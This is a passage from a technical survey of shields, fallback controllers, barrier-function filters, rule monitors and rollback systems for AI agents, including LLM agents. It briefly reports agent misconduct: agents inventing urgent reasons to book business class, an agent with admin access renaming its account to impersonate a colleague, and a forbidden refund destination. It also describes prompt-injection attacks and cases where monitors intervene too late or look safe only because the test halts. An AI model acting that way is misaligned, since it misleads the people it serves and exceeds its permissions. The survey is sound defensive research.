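In the three-step example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.2. If it takes the first risky action, the 10% chance of disaster uses up 0.1, leaving a budget of at most 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, for the state it reaches if it avoids disaster. The second risky action would need 0.19, so the shield blocks it. An agent that takes the safe action at the first step still has 0.2 and may take the risky action at the second step.

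Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows is safe and that, under some conditions, the agent loses essentially no reward compared with the best safe policy. This is consistent with the impossibility result because their shield receives information that a usual shield does not. The agent has to assign its budget to either room A or room B, not both, before the coin toss, so the shield doesn't have to guess.

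When the probability ranges come from samples, the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence. No number of samples can prove that an event never happens, so engineers also need to know which transitions are possible, or at least the lowest probability a possible transition can have. In tests in three simulated environments, shields based on the ranges met their safety targets. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often missed the targets when samples were few, although their agents earned good rewards. With too few samples, the ranges were so wide that no shield could meet the target. The researchers measured each safety rate on only 15 runs per evaluation, so the proof is stronger evidence than the measurements.

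### Safety filters for continuous systems

The game method needs a finite list of states, but a car's speed and position vary continuously. Control engineers replace the yes-or-no question of whether a state is in *W* with a number. Let ℓ(*x*) be the safety margin in state *x*, negative if the state is unsafe. For the car heading for a wall, it is the distance to the wall. The *safety value function* is the best achievable worst margin over time:

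*V*(*x*) = max over policies of the minimum over *t* ≥ 0 of ℓ(*x*(*t*)).

If disturbances such as wind can affect the system, the minimum covers those too. *W* is the set of states where *V*(*x*) ≥ 0.

Suppose the car can brake at up to 8 m/s², although the fallback in the earlier example used only 5. At speed *v* and distance *d*, the best policy is to brake as hard as possible, so *V* = *d* − *v*²/16. At 20 m/s and 60 metres from the wall, *V* is 35, so the car can stop 35 metres short. At the same speed and 20 metres from the wall, *V* is −5, and no policy can prevent the crash.

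In discrete time, with *f*(*x*, *u*) as the state that follows action *u*, the value function satisfies

*V*(*x*) = min{ℓ(*x*), max over *u* of *V*(*f*(*x*, *u*))}.

A program can start with *V* = ℓ and apply this equation until nothing changes. This is the deletion procedure for games, except that it updates margins instead of making deletions. The program usually stores *V* on a grid of points. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion, so the method is practical only for systems with few variables. Könighofer and colleagues note in their survey that no algorithm can compute the least restrictive filter for every continuous system.

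Once *V* is known, the simplest filter lets the agent do anything while *V* is comfortably positive and applies the best safe action when *V* approaches zero. This produces a sudden intervention at the last moment. A *control barrier function* gives a smoother one. It is a function *h* that is negative in every unsafe state and satisfies the following condition. Wherever *h*(*x*) ≥ 0, some available action *u* makes

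d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*(*x*)

for a fixed α > 0. The closer *h* is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. If the condition holds throughout, *h* at time *t* is at least *h*(0)e^(−α*t*), which never becomes negative. Yang and colleagues' barrier certificates establish safety under one fixed fallback, while a control barrier function only requires that a suitable action exists.

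The filter then solves a small optimization problem at each moment. It picks the action *u*<sub>act</sub> that minimizes

‖*u*<sub>act</sub> − *u*<sub>des</sub>‖²

among the available actions that satisfy the barrier condition. In many machines the rate of change depends linearly on the action. The condition is then linear too, and a computer can solve the problem very quickly.

The car example uses *h* = *d* − *v*²/16 and α = 0.5 per second. The barrier condition then limits the acceleration to at most −8 + 4*h*/*v*. The table shows the results when the agent requests an acceleration of 2 m/s² while driving at 20 m/s.

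| Distance to wall | *h* | Acceleration the filter applies |
|---|---|---|
| 75 m | 50 | +2 m/s² |
| 60 m | 35 | −1 m/s² |
| 45 m | 20 | −4 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 | −8 m/s² |

The filter starts to brake well before it has to. A larger α delays the braking, and with α = 1 the agent could still accelerate freely at 60 metres. The proof assumes continuous correction, so a filter that acts only every half second needs an extra margin, just as the simplex decision module did.

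Finding a valid *h* is the hard part. If *h* covers only part of *W*, the filter is safe but too strict. If *h* leaves some state with no available action that satisfies the condition, the optimization has no solution there and the guarantee is lost. Könighofer and colleagues report that one approach uses only affine barrier functions, which are easy to compute but make the filter too strict.

Another way to handle continuous systems is to prove a formula once and check it during operation. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, describe a train at position *x* that has to stop before point *e*. It may accelerate at rate *A* for a cycle of up to *T* seconds only if

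*x* + *vT* + *AT*²/2 + (*v* + *AT*)²/(2*B*) ≤ *e*,

where *B* is its braking rate. This is the earlier calculation for the car in symbols.

Their contribution applies to systems in which a number such as the braking rate is uncertain. The proof covers every value within certain bounds, which tighten as the train measures its own acceleration. Suppose the brakes have a nominal rate of 8 m/s², but at first engineers can guarantee only 3 m/s². At 20 m/s the shield must then allow 67 metres for braking. If measurements raise the guaranteed rate to 7 m/s², it must allow only 29 metres. Any state the shield has counted as safe remains so as the bounds tighten. Because the measurements contain random errors, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

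### Switching and shielding compared

Simplex allows an action only if every state it could lead to lies in the recoverable region *R* of its fallback, and a shield applies the same test using *W*. *R* is always part of *W*, because the fallback is itself a policy that keeps the system safe when it starts from any state in *R*. A shield with the same model therefore allows every action that simplex allows. The two sets are equal only if no other policy can keep the system safe once it is in a state where the fallback would fail.

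In the car example, with the car moving at 20 m/s and checks every half second, the fallback had to take over from an agent that might accelerate when the car was 54.35 metres from the wall, because the fallback braked at only 5 m/s². A shield that accounts for the car's full braking of 8 m/s² needs 10.25 + 21²/16 = 37.8 metres.

| | Simplex | Shield | Barrier filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of permitted states | *R*, for one fallback | *W*, for all policies | states with *h* ≥ 0, all within *W* |
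| Response to an unsafe proposal | fallback takes over | agent chooses again, or the shield substitutes a safe action | nearest permitted action |
| Work in advance | design the fallback and prove *R* | solve the game | find *h* |
| Work at each step | predict one cycle ahead | look up the permitted actions | solve a small optimization problem |

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues give two advantages of shielding. It leaves the agent free to choose among the safe actions, and it can enforce rules about time and order as well as fixed limits. The second advantage shrank when Maderbacher and colleagues extended simplex to handle deadlines by adding a clock to the state.

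The larger set also leaves less margin for errors in the model. At the edge of *W*, only one action may still prevent a violation, and if the model is slightly wrong, there may be none. A simplex system whose fallback is weaker than it could be switches earlier, which leaves some margin.

Solving a game takes time proportional to its number of states and transitions, and the number of states multiplies with every fact the model includes. Thirty yes-or-no facts give over a billion combinations. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues keep the analysis small by considering only the states the agent could soon reach, and they run it while the agent is still on its way to the next decision. In exchange, they give up any guarantee beyond *k* steps and any limit on how long the analysis takes.

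Simplex and shields also need different models of the environment. Both need to predict what the agent's next action could do. Beyond that, simplex only needs to model how the environment behaves while the fallback is in control, whereas a shield needs to model how it responds to every sequence of actions the shield relies on to keep the system safe. In the migration, a fallback that releases the lock needs a reliable model of one command, while a shield that uses all of *W* needs a model of every call that might help.

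## Building a fallback for a language-model agent

To guard an agent with a fallback, engineers need a record of the environment's state, a model of how each action changes that state, a measure of how close the state is to failure, and an alternative action they trust. All four are available for a car approaching a wall. The table compares that case with the database migration and with an agent that has free use of a computer.

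| | Car | Migration | Free use of a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | speed and distance | both databases, the lock and its age | files, accounts and remote services, most of them unobserved |
| Model of effects | laws of motion | time limits and results for a few commands | none that covers every command |
| Margin to failure | metres left after braking | minutes left on the lock | often none |
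| Trusted alternative | brake | release the lock | depends on what the agent has already done |

A shell command can run any program, and no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do. Many digital harms also happen without warning. A car gets steadily closer to a wall before it crashes, but an agent can expose a confidential file in one step, and no later action can make the file private again.

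Narrow tasks are easier to guard, partly because people can write down what must not happen. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents. Of these, 61% give the agent no safety rules, and another 24% give only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Five have general rules precise enough to check. All five test agents with a fixed job, such as changing airline bookings, and none is among the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents.

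The researchers then examined the requirements for three narrow agents, which handle airline bookings, a car's voice commands and medical records. A language model wrote the medical requirements, so a hospital's might differ. The researchers judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, 88 of them with simple checks, such as whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The other 33 mostly concern tone, invented facts, the order of a conversation, or judgements such as whether a customer has "explicitly" asked for compensation.

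### Learning a fallback in simulation

Checks of this kind can block a call but do not supply a better one. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, ReGuard, to evaluate another agent's proposed actions and replace those it classifies as dangerous.

The task is modelled as a *partially observable Markov decision process*. The environment has a true state *s*, which the agent never sees. The agent receives text descriptions instead, and its internal state *z* summarises the recent descriptions and actions. The safety margin ℓ(*s*), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget, depends on what happens in the environment, not on the agent's words.

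ReGuard learns *Q*(*z*, *a*), an estimate of the smallest margin that will occur after action *a* if the fallback then does its best. This is the safety value function, estimated from text. If *Q* is positive, the agent's action goes through. Otherwise, ReGuard substitutes the action with the highest *Q*. During training, each trial in a simulator moves *Q*(*z*, *a*) towards

(1 − γ)ℓ(*s*′) + γ min{ℓ(*s*′), max over *a*′ of *Q*(*z*′, *a*′)},

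where *s*′ and *z*′ are the states after the action and γ is 0.99. The minimum carries the bad result of a collision back to the earlier actions that made it unavoidable. The first term is there for a technical reason, because without it the repeated updates might not converge.

The model is a version of Llama-3.2 with about a billion parameters, and its scores for possible next words serve as the values of *Q*. Pandya and colleagues restricted the model to words that were likely under the original version. Developers who train language models by trial and error usually add a penalty instead, to keep the model close to its original wording. That penalty would shift the scores, which matters because ReGuard's alarm depends on whether a score is above or below zero.

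In their first environment, the agent steers a simulated car past two round obstacles at a constant 10 m/s. Every half second it reads a description of distances and angles, then chooses left, right or straight ahead. For this task, the researchers modified the training so that ReGuard also learned to reach the goal. They first let each fallback drive the whole way:

| Fallback | Reached the goal | Crashed or left the road |
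|---|---|---|
| Filter that sees the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Model trained to copy that filter's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on a language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |

The remaining runs did neither. ReGuard came within eight percentage points of a filter with perfect information, although it worked only from text. The comparison with GPT-5 is less informative because newer models, or GPT-5 with more time to reason, might do much better.

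ReGuard overestimates its ability to recover. It correctly classified 99% of the proposed actions after which its fallback could keep the car safe, but flagged only 56% of those after which the fallback would fail. A proven recoverable region can err only by excluding cases where the fallback would have worked.

### Why the guardrail that only stopped had the fewest failures

The researchers next used ReGuard to guard three Llama agents of different sizes, without retraining it for each. All three reached the goal more often with ReGuard than with any other guardrail tested. However, the lowest failure rate came from a guardrail that could only stop the agent. That guardrail was modelled on LlamaGuard, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe.

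The simulation ended when the guardrail stopped the agent, before the car hit anything, so the run counted as neither a failure nor a success. The guardrail did not raise the success rate. A real car moving at 10 m/s would have kept moving and hit the obstacle. A halting monitor can therefore look safe by its failure rate when the test stops the environment along with the agent.

The researchers also paired this monitor with fallbacks, including the one that had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs on its own. The success rate still barely improved, because the monitor had learned to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash, not whether it would make a later crash unavoidable.

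Suppose the car is heading for the centre of a round obstacle with a radius of 10 metres. Its tightest turn has a radius of 12 metres, so it must start turning at least 8.4 metres from the obstacle's edge. The car covers 5 metres between decisions. At 13 metres from the edge, the agent proposes to go straight, and a one-step monitor allows this because the car will still be 8 metres away. At 8 metres the monitor allows the same action again, although no turn can now prevent a crash, and it raises the alarm only at 3 metres. A monitor that accounts for the turning circle would intervene at 13 metres.

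### Shopping and giving advice

In the second environment, an agent must bring a shopping cart's total under a $50 budget before checkout, and it can remove at most five items. The margin is the budget minus the cart's total. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. Llama-3.2-1B, the model from which the researchers built ReGuard, succeeded with five, but a difference of two carts is weak evidence of improvement.

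This task also does not need a learned fallback. If removing some set of five items would bring the cart under budget, removing the five most expensive will too, and a few lines of ordinary code can do that. Training ReGuard for this task took 150 hours on one graphics processor.

In the third environment, ReGuard advises a simulated driver, played by another language model, and can influence the car only through this advice. When ReGuard gave advice only before actions it judged dangerous, the driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, and failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver that ignored any advice that did not sound urgent, success rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. However, the researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering action each time it wrote advice, so the experiment mainly measured how well it could persuade the driver to take that action.

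Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, though they note that statistical methods could bound a trained guardrail's errors. Training also requires a simulator that reports realistic outcomes, and it uses one fixed definition of failure. A learned fallback would make little sense for the company's migration, because engineers can write and test the command that releases the lock. ReGuard is more useful where nobody can write the right response in advance, but a realistic simulator may be just as hard to build in those cases.

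### Enforcing written procedures

Another group of designs starts from rules that a business already has, such as a refund policy, and checks each tool call against them. Some of these checks are very simple. Hong and colleagues added them to the three narrow agents they had studied:

| Agent | Runs with a violation, no checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
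| Airline bookings, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline bookings, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The checks are guaranteed to eliminate these violations, because the researchers counted only violations that the checks can detect. Task completion was not guaranteed to rise, but it did in every row. The gains for airline bookings are small enough to be due to chance. Completion likely rose because the agent uses the error message from a refused call to find a permitted way to finish the task.

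Agent-C checks a tool call against rules while the model is still writing it. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a shop's agent that must identify a customer before it looks up an order. The order must also belong to that customer, which Agent-C confirms by querying the shop's records. A *solver*, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together, tests whether the run so far plus the new call obeys the rules. If not, Agent-C goes back and has the model write something else. Commercial models do not expose the probabilities of every possible next word, so with them Agent-C requests a whole new call.

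Agent-C guarantees that no call breaks a rule, provided the rules express the policy correctly and the records are accurate. In tests on shop and airline tasks, it raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks the agents completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. In one case without Agent-C, Sonnet 4.5 tried to send a refund to a customer's PayPal account, although its instructions allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card.

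The replacement call comes from the same unverified model. If the model never proposes a permitted call, or runs out of retries, no call runs. Agent-C is therefore still a halting monitor in Schneider's theory, though it makes it much easier for the agent to continue.

### Contracts and advice about the next step

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) divides each rule into an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must keep. For example, the assumption might be that the approval service supplies valid information, and the guarantee might be that the agent refunds no more than the approved amount. If something goes wrong, the record shows whether the assumption or the guarantee failed. Each of these contracts also specifies whether its monitor blocks a forbidden call, redirects it to a safe alternative or refers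 it to a person. A redirection is a small fallback if somebody has established that the alternative is safe.

Tests of the system covered customer-service procedures in seven fields, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. *Success* is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and *safety* is the share of forbidden tasks that it did not carry out.

| Safeguard | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
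| None | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model as judge | 24% | 98% |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker agent, the safety rate was only 45% under written instructions but stayed at 98% under contracts. Success fell in one field, healthcare, because the agent did not try again after receiving a message about the blocked call, although it was free to do so.

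Xiao and colleagues also replayed recorded prompt-injection attacks from AgentDojo against 22 models. Contracts written without knowledge of the attacks cut their success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks the contracts missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, so a monitor of tool calls had nothing to block. Contracts built from the recorded attacks cut the rate to 1.7%, but the researchers tested them on those same attacks.

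The proof covers less than these results might suggest. It shows that if the assumption holds and the guarantee is a safety property, a contract gives the same verdict on a live run as on a recording of it. The running monitor uses a faster method that never reports a false violation of the formal rule, but it may report a real violation only after the violation has become unavoidable. In that case, the monitor has the same weakness as the one-step monitor in the driving test.

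*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) solves a game in advance, as a shield does. Its example is a travel manual. An agent must check the distance before booking, may not book a flight for a trip under 500 km, and may book business class only when the reason is urgent and economy is full. Without a safeguard, agents often invented an urgent reason or never booked anything.

Language models first translate the manual into temporal logic and rules about the contents of calls. The game is built from the temporal rules. Besides the calls that a shield would block, MENTOR marks the calls that would advance an unfinished duty, such as the booking. If the agent tries to book too early, MENTOR blocks the call and suggests checking the distance. It also prevents the agent from declaring the task finished while a duty remains, up to a limit on the number of calls. If a model's word probabilities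 are accessible, MENTOR can rule out forbidden tool names as the model writes and make useful ones more likely.

Anand and colleagues counted a task as successful only if the agent completed it and followed the manual in all five runs. For GPT-5.4 mini, the success rate rose from 34% to 61% on airline tasks and from 21% to 40% on shop tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 55% to 64% on the airline tasks, but only from 23% to 26% on the shop tasks, well within the margin of error. Llama 3.1 rose from 0% to 76% on a set of banking tasks. Other safeguards in the comparison often left agents repeating the same blocked call.

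The game is sound for the rules the program receives, but nobody has proved that those rules match the manual. Another language model converts written tool results into facts, such as whether a distance is over 500 km, and it can also make mistakes. Compliance fell when the researchers used weaker models to translate the manual or read the tool results.

MENTOR also relies on the agent to act on its suggestions. In the migration, it could identify releasing the lock as an unfinished duty and suggest the right command, but the ten minutes would still run out if the agent ignored the suggestion.

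### A fallback with a proof

Ciliberto and colleagues' design is the closest to a simplex architecture for tool calls. The agent has to prove that each call is safe. The control step between calls is a fallback controller that works without the agent's cooperation.

The safety theorem assumes that the proof checker accepts only valid proofs, the models of the tools cover every state the tools can cause, the trusted program runs as specified, and the control step can start the contract safely and keep it within its constraints. Given these assumptions, the proof is by induction, as it is for simplex. In the travel example, an attacker plants a message telling the agent to send a passport to a fake visa office. The call fails because the recipient is not on the approved list, so the system does not need to detect the deception.

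Because of the assumption about the control step, the parties must write constraints that the step can preserve from every permitted state. The permitted states must therefore form a recoverable region. Suppose releasing the lock takes up to a minute. The constraint "The lock has been held for at most ten minutes" does not work, because it permits the lock to be held for nine and a half minutes, when a release might not finish in time. The company would have to require that a release starts within nine minutes.

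Finding and checking a proof takes time, and the environment changes meanwhile, so each proof must remain valid for a stated number of control steps after the reading on which the agent based it. If the request takes longer, the program does not run it. The proof must also cover the whole call, because the control step cannot act while a call is running. Suppose the agent allows for six control steps of up to ten seconds each, or one minute in total, and copying the records takes up to six minutes. The agent can prove the copying safe only if the lock had been held for at most two minutes at the time of the reading, since 2 + 1 + 6 = 9. Without the delay, three minutes would have been acceptable.

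The proof must also cover every state consistent with what the agent can see. Some judgments, such as whether a hotel suits a family, can't be written as a formula. For these, the parties can appoint an expert in advance, either a person or a language model with a fixed prompt, and the system treats the expert's recorded answer as true. The theorem guarantees that the agent books only hotels with a high enough rating, but not that the ratings are accurate. This design also has no measured success rate to compare with those of the other designs.

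### Guaranteed Safe AI and ARIA's gatekeeper

Guaranteed Safe AI, a framework that Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies similar ideas to AI systems in general. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes and a verifier that checks whether the AI meets the specification in that model. The proposal also includes a trustworthy backup system that could take over from the AI. This resembles simplex on a larger scale and requires the same four ingredients. None of the designs above provides such a backup for an agent with unrestricted use of a computer.

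ARIA, a British government research agency, set out to build part of this. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original thesis, called for a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand the consequences of another agent's actions and keep that agent within agreed limits. Advanced AI models would help experts write the mathematical model and the specification, and would search for proofs that the probability of serious harm stays below a set bound. A verified program would check these proofs. A further training process would turn a powerful model into a network simple enough to verify. ARIA planned to demonstrate this in a narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid.

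Dalrymple also hoped to change how governments saw their choices. If governments believed that such systems could make advanced AI safe within 15 years and deliver over 5% of its economic value along the way, they might agree to use the most powerful AI only inside those systems.

Ammann's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), gives two reasons why the programme has since changed course. The first is that AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from adapting AI models to developing mathematical tools. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explained that broader and more powerful tools would achieve more than specialised AI systems built to use them. The second reason is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

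Neither reason is evidence about whether a gatekeeper would work. The revised programme still funds much of what a verified fallback would need, including languages for modelling complex systems, certificates such as barrier functions, and monitors that check whether the real environment still matches its model.

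## Recovering after an intervention: rollback, compensation and handover

Stopping an agent, or taking control from it, leaves its task half done. After a fallback controller brakes a car, somebody can drive on, but an agent interrupted during digital work may leave behind edited files, running jobs, paid invoices and messages that people have already read. No single method repairs all of these.

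### What has to be recovered

A company can restore its own files from saved copies and, with more effort, its running processes. It also has to restore the agent's *context*, the record of messages and tool results that the model uses to choose its next call. If the company restores the files but not the context, the agent will rely on work that no longer exists. Outside services such as banks and airlines keep their own records, so the company can only request a refund or a cancellation. Effects on people are the hardest to reverse, because the company cannot remove what a customer has learned from a message.

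Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to trace 95 failed runs back to their origins. The model assessed that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 runs, and it attributed 56 to a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. The paper also describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for an answer. Restoring its context would have ended the waiting but left the account with the wrong name.

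### Which actions can be undone

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five reversibility classes, each with a default rule for what an agent may do on its own.

| Class | What recovery takes | Default rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | nothing | act | compare two databases |
| R1, restorable | write back the saved earlier state | act, then notify | edit a private file that has a saved copy |
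| R2, compensable | a further action, at a known and limited cost | ask, or use an approved budget | book a hotel room with a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3, hard to recover | a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | ask every time | lock a database |
| R4, irreversible | impossible | never act alone | email a customer |

An action is in R1 only if somebody has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent's operator can restore it alone, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. Deleting the old database in the migration is therefore in R4 without a backup, but can move to R1 if the company has confirmed that it has a complete one. Locking the database is in R3 because the scheme puts every change to availability there, even though a single command releases the lock. Engineers cannot tell from the class alone how soon they have to act, which matters more for the lock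 than the effort of releasing it.

Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools, marking 333 as having no effect and 115 as irreversible. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings an AI had suggested, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were higher. Many differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. The labels are therefore a starting point that each company would have to check against its own systems.

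Their experiments also show that restoring a saved state exactly can destroy work that other people did later. In one test, an agent edited a file and a person then edited another paragraph. Restoring the saved file erased the person's work in all four versions of the test. A merge that compared the saved, edited and current versions removed only the agent's change, and it left the decision to a person when both had edited the same line. In a database test, dropping a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had added later. The database then matched its starting state, so a check against that state would have passed.

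### Checkpoint and restore

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, save the agent's context and its workspace, the folder of files it works on, each time the model makes a decision. An agent that is stuck can go back as follows:

1. It requests a list of earlier checkpoints, with a summary of what happened after each.
2. It picks one and writes a note about what went wrong.
3. The system restores the files and the context to that checkpoint.
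4. It adds the note to the restored context, and the agent continues from there.

The test used 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of requirements. After every failed submission, the agent learned only the first requirement it had missed. The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

| Method | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the present state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
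| Start again, with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue, with a monitor that blocks unsafe actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

For the smaller model, the advantage over starting again could be due to chance. The blocking monitor nearly halved GPT-5.4's success rate, another sign of how much a refusal can hurt performance when the agent has no good way to proceed.

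In one task, an agent had to repair an astronomy program and catalogue a set of files, six of which were deliberately malformed and had to stay that way. A wrong setting made the cataloguing tool overwrite those six. An agent that continued from there could only produce imitations of the originals. One that started again recovered them but lost its repairs to the program, and it never met all the requirements in 26 attempts. AgentRewind went back to the moment before the cataloguing, which kept the repairs and recovered the six files.

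A rollback has to restore both the files and the agent's context. With only the context restored, GPT-5.4 completed 43.9% of the tasks, fewer than with no rollback, presumably because the context no longer recorded the agent's changes to the files. It completed 65.9% with only the files restored.

The note to the restored agent can also mislead it, for example by describing progress that the rollback has removed. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps general lessons and discards claims about the current state. The agent can only request a rollback, and a separate reviewing model decides whether to grant it. The reviewing model also checks the run at intervals in case the agent has not noticed a problem. The system then selects the latest checkpoint at which the cause of the failure is absent. This raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage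 points over other methods.

AgentRewind restores nothing outside the workspace. It does not withdraw a request that has reached another company's server or undo a change to a program running elsewhere.

### How a restored agent can pay twice

Rolling back an agent without rolling back the outside world creates a new danger. Suppose an agent has to pay an invoice:

1. The system saves a checkpoint while the invoice is unpaid.
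2. The agent pays, and the bank transfers the money.
3. A later step fails, and the system restores the checkpoint.
4. The agent's context again shows an unpaid invoice, so it pays a second time.

AgentRewind rebuilds everything before the checkpoint from its log without rerunning any calls, so it does not repeat payments made before the checkpoint. The agent can still repeat a payment made after the checkpoint, unless its note mentions that payment.

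Conventional software guards against repeated requests with an *idempotency key*, a label that lets the receiving service recognise a request it has already carried out. Programs often compute the key from the request's contents. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that a language model writes its request anew each time, so a second request to pay "invoice 17" might refer to "invoice no. 17" and receive a different key.

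*ACRFence* (2026) describes a safeguard that sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible call. After a restoration, a language model compares each new call with the log. If the call has the same meaning as an earlier one, the safeguard returns the recorded answer without running the call. If the call differs in substance, for example in the recipient, the safeguard blocks it until someone explicitly opens a new branch of the run. The safeguard also warns the agent before it reuses a spent credential. If the model mistakes a repeat for a new request, the safeguard still blocks the call, but if it mistakes a genuine second order for a repeat, the order silently fails to go out.

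### Holding effects back until a commit

Recovery is much easier if the agent's actions have not yet had any outside effect. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) borrows the *transaction* from databases, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. While the agent works, its file changes go into a shadow copy, which the agent sees as if it were real. Messages and other outside actions wait in an outbox. Cordon also records which results the agent used to produce each change or message. At the end, it checks the whole task against the company's policy. If the task passes, Cordon makes the file changes real and sends the messages. Otherwise, it discards both.

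This catches violations that no single call reveals. An agent might read a log that contains a password, summarise it, and post the summary in a chat. Cordon can trace the summary back to the password before it is posted. The researchers built 45 workflows with such risks. An unguarded agent caused the harmful effect in all 45, and Cordon stopped all 45 beforehand. Stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14, detected 5 too late and missed 26. Since the researchers designed the workflows around risks that Cordon tracks, the comparison shows how much the extra information helps, but not how often Cordon would miss a risk that its policy does not describe.

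In 15 trials with failed tasks, Cordon discarded the changes in a median of about four milliseconds, and the task could resume every time. Resetting the files with Git, the standard version-control program, left stray files behind, and the task could never resume. With an added cleanup command, the task could resume in 12 of the 15 trials, and the remaining failures involved file permissions. On two sets of harmless tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

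Cordon also has rules for recovering from its own crashes. It cancels any transaction that had only been prepared, and repeats the final check if the crash interrupted it. If a command was partly finished, a person has to review what happened. Cordon resends a message that may already have gone out only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

Cordon's design assumes that outside effects can wait until the end, but often they cannot. The migration agent, for example, has to hold a lock on the real database while it copies the records, because a lock on a shadow copy would not stop customers from writing to the real one. Once an outside effect has happened, Cordon can only record it and leave the repair to someone else.

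### Compensating in reverse order

For work that has to take effect step by step, database researchers proposed the *saga* in 1987. Each step *T*ᵢ is a small transaction of its own, and designers pair it with a compensating action *C*ᵢ that offsets it. If step *T*ⱼ fails, the system runs

*C*ⱼ₋₁, *C*ⱼ₋₂, …, *C*₁.

The sequence begins with *C*ⱼ₋₁ because the method assumes that a failed step leaves nothing behind.

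*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to groups of language-model agents. In its example, the agents book a flight to Berlin, a hotel, a train to Cologne, a second hotel and a flight home. If the second hotel is full, the system cancels the train, the first hotel and the flight, in that order, then replans the affected part of the trip. To do so, it has to log confirmation numbers, cancellation deadlines and which booking depends on which. The agent's context is a poor place to keep these records because models lose track of details in long tasks.

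Cancelling bookings may cost money, so the result is an acceptable state rather than the original one. Sagas also let others see and act on the intermediate states. If a friend books the same train to join the traveller, cancelling the traveller's ticket does not cancel the friend's.

Chang and Geng's experiments test planning more than compensation. In one, Claude 3.7 had to replan a family's Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay. Its plan sent the cook out while the turkey was in the oven and moved dinner to 6:30, although the instructions ruled out both. SagaLLM keeps such constraints in external storage and has separate agents check the plan against them. The experiments did not involve reversing a real booking, and the models date from early 2025.

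Compensating in strict reverse order can be wrong when there is a deadline. Suppose the migration stops just after the agent has redirected the service. The system then has to point the service back to the old database (up to two minutes), delete the copy (say four) and release the lock (one). In that order, the compensating actions take up to seven minutes, so they have to start within three minutes of the lock being set. But deleting the copy does not require the lock. If the system releases the lock after pointing the service back, and only then deletes the copy, it can start as late as minute seven.

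### An undo agent, and undo plans made in advance

STRATUS is a system of agents that diagnose and repair faults in cloud services. According to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), it divides a repair into bounded transactions and saves a checkpoint before each. An undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken. After each transaction, STRATUS scores how severe the fault now is and uses the score to determine whether to keep the changes or have the undo agent reverse them. This is meant to prevent failed repairs from leaving the service worse off than before. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey, reports that STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two benchmarks.

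The rule protects only what the severity score measures, so a repair that fixed an outage by publishing customer data might well improve the score. The undo agent also needs a way to reverse every action on its stack, and an outside service may not offer one.

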